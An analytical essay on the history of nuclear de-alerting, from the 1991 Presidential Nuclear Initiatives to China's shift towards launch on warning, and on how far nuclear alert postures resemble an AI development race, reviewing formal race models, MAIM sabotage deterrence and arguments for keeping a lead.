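Bush won a second term in 2004 and Obama in 2012, and alert levels were not a serious issue in either election. Specialists, retired officers and groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists kept complaining, but voters did not punish either man. This is thin evidence of public opinion, since few voters can have known about the promises, but it does suggest that a president would have gained little by keeping them.

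The risks to him were also lopsided. Nobody would notice if he left the missiles alone and nothing went wrong. But if he made them slower to launch and a crisis followed, his opponents would say he had weakened the country, and they could quote warnings from his own Pentagon. The benefit of de-alerting is a war that doesn't happen, which no president can point to in a campaign. So a leader could believe that de-alerting would make the missiles safer and still spend his time on other things.

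The most convincing explanation is that neither president pushed hard enough to overcome the Pentagon's preference for the existing posture. The strategic argument gave the Pentagon a respectable reason to keep that posture, and the dispute over "hair-trigger" and the link with disarmament made advocates easier to ignore. Russian reluctance then ruled out the joint agreement that Obama had promised to seek. It is hard to say how much each of these mattered, because they all worked against de-alerting. There would be better evidence for the official explanation if either president had ordered the change and then withdrawn the order because of strategic objections, but neither ordered it.

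There was also never an obviously good time to de-alert. When relations were friendly, the danger seemed remote. Russian opponents told the EastWest Institute seminar that de-alerting was unnecessary because high alert had not stopped the two countries from becoming partners. Some Americans there said relations had not improved enough since 1991 to change the basics of deterrence. By 2016 relations were much worse, and Wright argued that this made de-alerting more urgent. He also reported that China's military was pressing to put its own missiles on high alert for the first time. But although hostility makes a false alarm more dangerous, it also makes any president more reluctant to take missiles off high alert.

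## Which steps succeeded, and what did they have in common?

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered the Air Force to take its nuclear bombers off alert at once. He also took 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines off alert. According to Blair and colleagues, this took only a few days.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, responded on 5 October by announcing that he would deactivate more than 500 land-based missiles and six missile submarines, hold his bombers at low readiness and confine rail-based missiles to their garrisons.

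Both men also reduced the readiness of their tactical weapons, the shorter-range ones meant for battlefields and naval combat. Bush withdrew the ground-launched ones from bases abroad and took nuclear weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft. Gorbachev did much the same at sea and separated the warheads from his air-defence missiles. Over the following months the two countries moved many thousands of tactical warheads into central depots. These exchanges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, and they produced the largest reduction in nuclear readiness any governments have made.

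### How two presidents did it without a treaty

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. For three days, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff held the power to launch nuclear weapons. NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, writes that the coup attempt convinced Bush that Soviet instability was a serious threat. Soviet warheads were spread across republics that might soon become separate countries, and they would be safer in a few guarded depots.

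Some of Bush's advisers already had proposals ready. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had asked his staff to study tactical weapons, and they recommended giving up nuclear artillery shells. The shells were expensive and troublesome, and accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff, under Paul Wolfowitz, strongly opposed the recommendation. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had wanted to get rid of the nuclear cruise missiles on ships since the mid-1980s. General Butler, who was then in charge of the bombers and land-based missiles, advised Bush to stand the bombers down.

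So the Pentagon was no more united in 1991 than it was later, but senior officers were among those who wanted change, and the president decided the matter himself instead of waiting for a departmental review. Very few people took part. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* cites the former Pentagon official Susan Koch as saying that the State Department was shut out until the last moment. A small team from the defence and foreign ministries drafted the Soviet reply. Civilian opponents in the Pentagon still succeeded in having a good share of the warheads for the naval cruise missiles stored, and the United States did not decide to retire them until 2010.

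Bush deliberately avoided a treaty. START I, which he had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. NATO had wanted to make the removal of nuclear artillery from Europe depend on talks with Moscow, but Bush said starting such talks "would only perpetuate these systems". He didn't need to bargain because he could do without the weapons whatever Gorbachev did.

Neither president's announcement provided for inspections. The START I treaty later covered the destruction of the Minuteman II silos, and the United States destroyed the last one at the end of 1997. But no foreign inspector ever counted the tactical warheads that either country stored or dismantled, and outsiders still don't know how fully Russia kept its promises. Both governments could accept this uncertainty because each still had thousands of warheads on missiles ready to fire.

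The timing of Gorbachev's measures and their close match to Bush's suggest that Bush's example helped prompt them. But Sokov and Potter find that the Soviet government's reasons were close to the American ones, so Gorbachev may have wanted to do much of this anyway. The episode shows that a rival may follow an unconditional first step when it has its own reasons to take the same step. It is much weaker evidence that such a step can persuade a reluctant rival.

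### Were these weapons that nobody wanted?

Ford thinks advocates of de-alerting make too much of 1991. He writes that a government can easily slow down weapons it would rather be rid of, and also weapons it has beyond a core force that stays on alert. The second objection is stronger than the first.

The first objection is right about the missiles. START I already required the United States to destroy the Minuteman IIs, and the Poseidon submarines were also being phased out. Bailey and Barish classify the Minuteman II step as deactivation and doubt that deactivated forces could ever return to service, since the trained crews and the budget would be gone. Some officials came to think that de-alerting meant only retiring weapons. When reporters asked in the early 2000s whether the Pentagon was de-alerting warheads by putting them in reserve, Assistant Secretary of Defense J. D. Crouch replied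 that the word usually referred to weapons "you have decided to retire".

Much of the later fall in the number of weapons on alert also came from retirement, as the United States scrapped missiles and put fewer warheads on the rest. General Habiger, then in charge of STRATCOM, said in 1998 that the country had a little over 2,300 nuclear weapons on alert. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that it had about 920 by 2012. The missiles that remained were as quick to launch as before.

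The bombers are harder to dismiss, because the United States meant to keep them and did. The Air Force had also worked hard to make them quick to launch. According to the EastWest Institute, half of them were on fifteen-minute alert from 1959 to 1967, and about a third after that. When Soviet submarines came within a certain distance of the coast, crews had to stay close to their aircraft. If the submarines came nearer, the crews sat in the cockpits, and then moved the bombers to the runway. The Air Force fitted starter cartridges to all eight of the B-52's engines, instead of two, to save a few minutes.

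Bush took the bombers off alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that they can take off within 24 hours, while Kristensen and McKinzie think that loading them with nuclear weapons would take a few days. By 2012 the Air Force kept a few hundred of the bombers' weapons at two bases and the rest in central storage, so an enemy who struck without warning could have destroyed most of the bomber force with a handful of warheads. Opponents of de-alerting warn against this kind of vulnerability, but the United States has tolerated it for decades because an attacker would still face its missiles.

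Bailey and Barish, who opposed further de-alerting, say the bomber step was meant to save money and improve safety. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed several times, and in Greenland in 1968 the conventional explosives in four bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Both are good reasons to take a weapon off alert even if its owner values it, so the bomber step refutes Ford's first objection. It fits his second, because Bush could take the bombers off alert only while other forces stayed ready.

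The bombers' readiness also mattered least in a false alarm, because a commander could launch them on an uncertain warning and then call them back, which is impossible with missiles. Bush therefore took the bombers off alert but left the newer missiles on it. Gorbachev's matching promise may have required no change, since the Union of Concerned Scientists says the Soviet Union had never routinely kept armed bombers on alert.

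Lowering the bombers' readiness did have a drawback. In 2007 a B-52 flew across the United States with six nuclear cruise missiles that nobody knew were on board. The EastWest Institute mentions lower alert levels, less training and less attention to the nuclear mission as explanations. The Air Force responded by adding a fourth B-52 squadron, so that one squadron at a time could concentrate on nuclear work. The incident supports Bailey and Barish's prediction that crews who practise less will make more mistakes, although this mistake was a failure to keep track of weapons and did not bring anyone closer to a launch.

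NATO slowed another force that it meant to keep. During the Cold War, some of its fighter-bombers in Europe could have left on a nuclear mission within minutes. The alliance lengthened that response time to weeks in 1995 and to months in 2002. The American bombs stayed in vaults under the floors of the aircraft shelters. This was true de-alerting, and again other weapons backed up the slower ones.

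1991 is at most a precedent for slowing the American silo missiles while submarines stay ready at sea. The silo missiles would then be surplus in Ford's second sense, as the bombers were. But the Air Force would gain less than it did from taking bombers off alert. Keeping bombers on alert required crews and fuel and risked crashes, whereas the EastWest Institute describes a silo missile's natural state as being switched on and ready, so slowing it would save little money.

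### Britain and France

Britain took its main step in 1998, when it announced that only one submarine would be on patrol at a time, with 48 warheads, and that the submarine would need several days' notice to fire instead of the few minutes needed during the Cold War. Britain also scrapped its nuclear bombs, which left the submarines as its only nuclear force. In 2010 it announced a further cut to 40 warheads and no more than eight working missiles on each submarine.

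Unlike the American bombers, the British submarine did not become easier to destroy when its launch time was lengthened, which probably made the change easier to accept. But outsiders cannot check whether Britain keeps to the notice period it declares. In 2012, Kristensen and McKinzie still counted the British warheads as on alert, though they noted that these probably took longer to launch than American ones.

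France scrapped its land-based missiles and cut the number of submarines on patrol from two to one, though a second could leave port at short notice. It also took nuclear weapons off its aircraft carrier in normal times. The French government says that its forces now take longer to respond, but it has not said how long. President Jacques Chirac said in 2006 that some submarine missiles carried fewer warheads, but that reduction was meant to give France more flexible options against regional enemies, not to make the weapons safer.

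Both countries still followed these practices in 2012. They gave up little by taking these steps because the Soviet threat had faded and both governments trusted their submarines to stay hidden.

### China, India and Pakistan

China, India and Pakistan kept their weapons slow to launch from the start, rather than slowing them later. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated in 2012 that none of the three had any warheads on alert, because all of them stored the warheads apart from the missiles, and China's were not in military custody.

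Specialists were less sure about China than this suggests. At the EastWest Institute's seminar in 2009, some thought China had about thirty missiles on continuous alert, of which eighteen, in silos, could be launched in about twenty minutes and the other twelve in about half an hour. Others thought its long-range missiles stood in their silos without fuel or warheads, as they had during the Cold War. To explain such restraint, the institute suggested that China may have lacked the technology to fight a nuclear war and that its scientists had more say over the weapons than its soldiers did. The main reason it gave was that China's leaders saw nuclear weapons as a means of political pressure, for which owning some was almost enough.

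China also had no early-warning system, so it could not have launched on warning of an attack and gave up little by keeping its warheads in storage. When China's military began pressing for missiles on alert, it wanted an early-warning system too. In 2016, the Union of Concerned Scientists hoped the United States could influence the debate in China by taking its own missiles off alert, but the United States kept them on alert.

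China's arsenal has since grown quickly. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads and is producing more. The US Defense Department expects it to have over 1,000 by 2030. The department called the build-up "historic", according to *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025).

A country can enlarge its arsenal without preparing to launch it faster. In *Launch on warning*, Gorgoń (2026) argues that China's sensors and chain of command reveal more about its intentions than its number of warheads does, and that they show a shift towards launching on warning. The Pentagon has said for several years that China is working towards what the Chinese military calls an "early warning counterstrike". China has also built about 300 new missile silos in its northern deserts. Silos are easy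 targets, so they are more useful to a country that can launch before an attack lands.

Drawing on Chinese sources, Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the size and shape of China's nuclear force have always depended on whom its leaders saw as their main adversary, which used to be the Soviet Union. This is a good argument against the view, held by many people in Washington, that China has abandoned its old policy of a small deterrent and is racing to match the United States. But it does not rule out a higher alert level, because a country that only wants to retaliate may still want to launch quickly if it doubts that its missiles would survive.

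Chinese military researchers do have such doubts. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies in which researchers worry that American AI could help find and strike the country's missiles. If hiding a missile no longer protects it, launching it early looks more attractive. Kristensen and McKinzie warned in 2012 that a large power with weapons on alert could push a smaller one to put its own on alert. This could happen without either government intending it. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) thinks that widening gaps in perception are shaping the relationship more than deliberate strategy is.

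China has very probably moved towards being able to launch on warning. It is much less clear that its leaders have decided to rely on that ability, or that most of their warheads are now on missiles ready to fire. In SIPRI's figures for January 2026, Russia and the United States still had nearly all the warheads on high alert.

India and Pakistan still kept their warheads separate in 2016, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Like China, they had no significant early-warning systems, and separate storage also made the weapons easier to control. The practice has probably weakened in India, which announced its first patrol by a missile submarine in 2018. A submarine would be little use as a deterrent without its warheads on board.

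A low alert level that comes from habit or missing technology can therefore disappear without anyone breaking a promise. None of the three governments had agreed with a rival to keep its weapons slow to launch, so none had to withdraw from an agreement before shortening the launch time.

### Two agreements that changed little

The detargeting pledge of 1994 was popular with governments. Yeltsin had proposed it in 1993. Britain made a similar agreement with Russia within a month of the pledge, and China made one with Russia in 1994 and another with the United States in 1998. At the treaty conference of 2000, all five recognised nuclear powers declared that their weapons were not aimed at any country, though they left this out of their 2010 joint statement.

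Detargeting was popular because it required no military sacrifice. Blair and colleagues write that missile commanders could reload the targets within seconds, while Kristensen and McKinzie say it would take minutes. STRATCOM accepted the idea as a step with "significant political potential but no deterrent or war fighting impact". Neither side could check what was in the other's guidance computers.

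The pledge may not even have made an accidental Russian launch less dangerous. According to Blair and colleagues, a Russian missile launched without a programmed target would automatically switch back to its wartime target. A Russian expert at the EastWest Institute's seminar disagreed, saying that missiles in this mode could not be launched at their designated targets. Public sources do not show who was right.

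The joint warning centre planned in 1998 and 2000 would have been more useful. It grew out of the Clinton administration's worries about Russia's warning system after the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995. The centre could have covered missiles and space rockets launched by other countries, such as Norway's, as well as American and Russian launches. The two governments also planned to develop an observation satellite together.

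The centre never opened. Brown and Lewis write that the project languished under Clinton and George W. Bush, and Obama's officials had little success in reviving it. The two militaries would have had to show each other what their sensors could detect and keep cooperating for years, even when their governments quarrelled. In 1991, by contrast, each president only had to give orders to his own forces.

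### Giving leaders more time instead

By 2010 some specialists had concluded that the debate over making weapons slower to launch was stuck, and they focused instead on how long leaders have to decide. Ford argued that year that high alert is dangerous only when combined with short warning and a reason to fire before the attack lands. By that argument, missiles could stay on high alert if leaders no longer felt they had to fire early.

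The EastWest Institute had reached a similar position in 2009. It wanted both countries to plan to retaliate after an attack instead of launching on warning, and to treat physical changes to the weapons as only one part of this change. It suggested better protection for forces and command systems, warning sensors that could better distinguish real attacks from false alarms, and a way to destroy a single stray missile in flight.

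The missile defences that Ford wanted alongside better command systems are the weak part of his plan. An American president with good defences might feel able to wait, but a Russian president might fear that the United States could strike first and then shoot down the few missiles that survived, which would give him a stronger reason to launch early. Protecting the command system is less threatening, because it helps a country retaliate without weakening its rival's ability to do so.

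Brown and Lewis wanted the president to stop requiring a prompt response in his orders to the military, and to ask for several options that assume the weapons will be held back for days or longer. The forces would have to practise retaliating over several days, and planners would have to be able to draw up new options to suit the situation. Some submarines would stay on alert to give the president time to find out who had attacked, and with what, before he responded.

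Obama took a partial step in June 2013, when his new guidance directed the Pentagon to "examine further options to reduce the role Launch Under Attack plays" in American planning, while keeping the ability to launch under attack.

The visible results are small. The silo missiles are still on alert, and a president who heard of an attack today would have no more time to launch them than before. If planners have really built options around waiting, he would lose less by waiting and find it easier to do so. But the war plans are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether planners have done this. In 2016 the Union of Concerned Scientists still described launch on warning as a procedure the military frequently rehearsed.

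New guidance is also easier to undo than a safety switch, since a later president can secretly sign a replacement. A rival can't see the change, so it has no reason to relax its own posture. Changing the guidance avoids the danger of a re-alerting race and most of the objections that stopped de-alerting, but largely because it leaves the missiles as they are.

### What the lasting steps shared

The clearest pattern in the record is that governments that slowed the launch of weapons they meant to keep could still retaliate if attacked. The bombers were backed by missiles, NATO's aircraft were backed by the rest of the American arsenal, and the British submarine was hidden. China's restraint has weakened as its military has lost confidence that its missiles would survive an attack. This pattern fits the argument that a race to put weapons back on alert is most dangerous when neither side has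 a force that can survive an attack.

The lasting steps were also ones a government could carry out alone, by giving orders to its own forces, and they often saved money. Inspections played almost no part, but governments had chosen steps where cheating by the other side would have mattered little. Inspections could still be necessary for a larger step, such as taking all weapons off alert, where a country would have far more to fear from cheating.

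The few successful steps mostly date from the decade after the Cold War, when relations were good and budgets were shrinking. Those conditions may have made reductions easier, but good relations were not enough on their own, since the Minuteman IIIs stayed on alert through the same years.

| Step | Who acted | Did it cost a valued capability? | Did anyone verify it? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
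| Older missiles and submarines off alert, 1991 | United States and Soviet Union | Little; the American ones were due for retirement | Not at first; START I later covered the US silos | Yes, in the United States, which destroyed the silos |
| Bombers off alert, 1991 | United States, with a matching Soviet promise | Yes for the United States; perhaps not for the Soviet Union | No inspections | Yes, at least until 2016 |
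| Tactical warheads into storage, 1991–92 | United States, Soviet Union, then Russia | Some, though many were obsolete | No | Largely in the United States; uncertain in Russia |
| Detargeting, from 1994 | All five recognised nuclear powers | No | No | As a pledge, though missing from the 2010 joint statement |
| NATO aircraft slowed to weeks, then months, 1995 and 2002 | NATO | Yes, but other forces covered for it | No inspections | Yes, at least until 2012 |
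| Several days' notice to fire, 1998 | Britain | Speed, but not survival | No | Yes, at least until 2012 |
| Fewer patrols and slower response | France | Some | No | Yes, at least until 2012 |
| Warheads kept apart from missiles | China | Little, while it had no early warning | No | Weakening |
| Warheads kept apart from missiles | India and Pakistan | Little | No | Until at least 2016; probably weakening in India |
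| Joint warning-data centre, 1998–2000 | United States and Russia | Secrecy, but no weapons | Never reached that stage | Never opened |
| Guidance to rely less on launch under attack, 2013 | United States | No; it kept the option | Outsiders cannot check | The Biden administration reaffirmed it in 2022; the effect is unknown |

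## How far does an AI race resemble a nuclear alert posture?

Governments gave up little by taking the nuclear steps that lasted. They could still retaliate if attacked, and keeping weapons that took longer to launch often saved money. An AI company that slows down gives up revenue and has no guarantee of keeping its place in the race.

The most basic difference is that a missile's alert level determines how soon a crew can use a weapon that already exists, while a racing posture determines how fast a company or state makes its AI more capable. If crews switched a Minuteman to "safe" for a year and then switched it back, they would have the same missile as before. A company that stopped training for a year would come back with year-old models, while its rivals would have newer ones.

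Slowing AI development also reduces the danger less quickly than taking missiles off alert. Nobody can fire a missile on a false alarm while its safety switch is on, but a pause in training leaves the existing models in use. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing AI firms whose risk of disaster depends on how far the best AI is ahead of safety. In their model, that risk falls during a pause only as safety catches up.

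Developing AI faster also earns money, which keeping missiles on alert does not. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, so a faster firm earns more even if no firm ever reaches a finish line.

### What the slower side stands to lose

A president who waits too long under attack could lose silos and command posts within half an hour, while a company that falls behind loses customers and investors over months and usually has a chance to win them back with a better product.

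States also fear an outcome closer to the nuclear case, in which a rival could attack without facing retaliation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider what a state might do if it alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might locate the other side's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence good enough to stop any retaliation. Either way, the other side could no longer rely on the survivable forces that have made slower-to-launch weapons tolerable, and it might never recover.

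There are serious doubts that a lead in AI would let a country find its rival's missile submarines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to find them. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. If they are right, a nuclear power can come second in the AI race and still be secure, because its submarines would deter an attack by a rival with better AI. Companies have no comparable protection if they fall behind. But nobody can test these claims yet, and a government that merely suspects its submarines are becoming visible may act as if they were.

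If the winner of an AI race builds a system it cannot control, the damage may reach everyone, including the winner and rivals who were careful. A mistaken nuclear launch would also be a disaster for both sides, but it would come from a failure of the alert system, whereas an AI disaster could come from succeeding at what the racers were trying to do.

### How many rivals, and how well they see each other

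Two governments could settle most of the nuclear alert problem between them, but the AI race is between companies within countries as well as between governments. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects, in 37 countries, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive tasks. Only a handful of companies compete at the frontier, but even they outnumber the two governments in the nuclear case.

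AI is also harder to observe than a nuclear arsenal. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise, so two rivals might both believe they are ahead. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a submarine at sea, whose readiness outsiders cannot determine.

| Feature | Nuclear alert | AI race |
|---|---|---|
| What speed governs | How soon a crew can use an existing weapon | How fast capability grows |
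| What the slow side fears | Losing its weapons or command posts before it can retaliate | Losing customers (companies) or military power (states) |
| Usual timescale | Minutes | Months |
| Is losing final? | Possibly, if an attack destroys the means of retaliation | Usually not for a company; disputed for a state |
| Is there a secure second place? | Yes, with hidden submarines and a command system that survives | Perhaps, for states with nuclear weapons; not for companies |
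| Can rivals see each other's position? | Silos and bases, but often not readiness | Released models, but mostly not internal ones |
| Number of parties | Two governments have nearly all the alert warheads | Several companies and at least two leading states |
| Does speed pay in peacetime? | No, it costs money | Yes |

### Objections to the nuclear analogy

In 2023, Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison described three differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Governments built nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI and may give little weight to the national interest. Nuclear weapons need large physical plants, while AI is digital and small laboratories can advance it. AI also changes so fast that the technology under negotiation may no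 longer matter by the time diplomats finish.

The objection about physical plants is the weakest for now, because frontier models need huge numbers of advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the chips to uranium, which gave the states that controlled it a way to enforce rules. This dependence may not last, since Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. The objection about speed is much stronger, because START I took nine years to negotiate and an agreement on today's AI models would be useless if it took that long.

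Fujimoto and Benz still use the analogy, arguing that the stakes are comparable, that no other field has such a long record of hostile superpowers agreeing on ways to check each other, and that AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence. That last point makes the analogy convenient but doesn't show that it is accurate. The record they have in mind also consists largely of treaties that limited how many weapons each side could have. Like those treaties, and unlike de-alerting, pacing limits how much capability each party builds up. But it would also have to be quick to agree on and possible to reverse, like the informal steps of 1991.

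### Why close rivals cut corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the main formal model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability *s*, using the winning team's *s*, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

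A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team gives up when these are equal, which happens when

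*s* = Δ/*e*.

This is the highest safety level at which the leader can still expect to win. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20% risk of disaster. A closer rival leaves the leader less room for precautions, so if the lead shrinks to 0.1, the risk rises to 90%.

Information can therefore do harm, since it tells teams that they are close. If no team knows any capability, even its own, all choose *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. If each knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so only weak teams gamble. With *μ* set at 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

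| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk, and in these examples so do extra teams. There are exceptions. When enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, the race is safer if every team knows everything than if each knows only about itself.

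The model leaves out much of what makes AI competition hard to slow. In it, teams choose once and never respond to each other. The highest score always wins, no team earns anything before the race ends, and no team considers a disaster worse than a victory by its most hated rival. Later models drop these assumptions, and some of the results change.

### When rivals can respond to each other

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so the weaker side sometimes wins. Rivals then compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and this benefit usually outweighs the harm when rivals learn that they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore safer than private knowledge, unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

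In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can each choose any speed from 0 (stopping) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time, while safety advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. Firms that pace keep level with safety and face no risk of disaster. Firms that race get ahead of safety and face a growing or constant risk, which Fudenberg and Koh convert into a single average rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

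Let *α* be how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits and *β* how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If both firms pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because its rival's slower progress hurts it less. A leader that slows alone gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. If the rate of disaster is below the lower figure, restraint can't last, because either firm would do better by racing. If it is above the higher figure, a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that always raced. Between the two figures, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

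In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g*, the rate at which safety advances, is 0.5, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. If *g* is 0.9 instead, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms that pace themselves give up less speed.

The result changes if each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, after a delay *L*. A firm that cheats can then race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the other reacts. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, provided the risk never climbs too high as the firms race ahead. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators reveal internal progress.

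The two models deal with different uses of information, so this only seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. A leader who learns that a rival is close has a reason to cut corners, but a firm that can see whether its rival is keeping to a slower pace has a reason to keep to it too. Openness is therefore more useful when there is a slowdown to protect than in an unrestrained race.

In the middle range, the threat of racing again after any violation sustains the slower pace. The firms in the model observe each other's progress after a delay but without error. Real companies could mistake a rival's new data centre or unexpectedly good model for a violation, as radar crews misread the Norwegian rocket. That could start the AI counterpart of a re-alerting race, in which each company hurries back to full speed because it fears the other will restart first.

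Starting a slowdown may be as hard as sustaining one. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If the firms cannot observe each other well, each keeps racing in the hope that the other will stop first.

### More firms, worse disasters

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). But if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too.

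In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume a 15% chance that racing to superintelligence ends in a catastrophe, which can be worse than losing the race. In a simplified version of their model, two states are evenly matched, and a state that races alone is sure to get there first. Victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each state. If both pause, superintelligence arrives later and safely, and each state still has an even chance of reaching it first, which is worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is less than 0.5 once *C* is above about 2.3.

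But a state that pauses while the other races gives up the victory and still faces the 15% risk, so racing is better however large *C* is. Two states that both consider catastrophe more than 2.3 times as bad as victory is good would therefore each pause if the other paused and race if the other raced, which puts them in much the same position as Schelling's householder and burglar.

In the full model, a state that fears a catastrophe enough can pause even when its rival is racing, because it may still win by luck. But a frightened leader may also pause while a less frightened laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and expert statements as signs that people increasingly fear a catastrophe. But their model depends on how much governments fear one, and a signed statement is weak evidence of that.

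An experiment gives some support to the idea that rivals' behaviour matters more than the size of the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

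Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Both findings contradicted the researchers' advance predictions. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also report that players who were behind took more risks, but this result depended on how they analysed the data, so it is less certain than the paper's title implies. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could hit everyone.

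### Deterrence by sabotage

In these models, a state can slow a rival only by changing its incentives. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could also sabotage the rival's project. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, others sabotage it, first with covert cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing its data centres. A state that expects this would not make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, let rivals see into their data centres, and build those centres far from cities.

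The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but the logic is nearly the reverse. Nuclear deterrence is stable when neither side can destroy the other's forces, while MAIM works only as long as each side can destroy the other's AI project. A state that buried or dispersed its data centres would undermine MAIM. MAIM also requires a government to act on uncertain evidence before its rival succeeds. The government's leader would have months instead of minutes, but would otherwise resemble a president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the pursuit of an AI breakthrough could tempt rivals to strike before it was too late.

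Rendall and colleagues doubt the threat is credible. They think cyberattacks might not be enough, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. But they say a government might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as Kennedy risked war over the missiles in Cuba. Supporters of MAIM can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty. Even Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, accept in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that attacks or the threat of them could make a big lead harder to achieve. The threat may therefore discourage an open attempt at dominance, but it is a poor way to stop gradual progress, because no particular model obviously justifies an attack.

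### Keeping a lead or refusing to race

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for staying ahead. He feared that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. He also thought a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by spending extra months on safety, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his view that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful".

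The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this, since a bigger lead allows more safety. But the leader has to choose to use the lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. They also argue that Aschenbrenner assumed China would neither attack first nor refuse American terms, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. A rival that is told it must accept rules dictated by the winner also has a strong reason to close the gap, and the race is most dangerous when the gap is narrow.

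Rendall and colleagues argue that racing defeats its own purpose, because the country that starts a race may lose it, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a decisive advantage requires somebody to stay in control of the leading AI. The rapid self-improvement that could produce a big lead would also make it easier to lose control, and if that happened, nobody would have the advantage.

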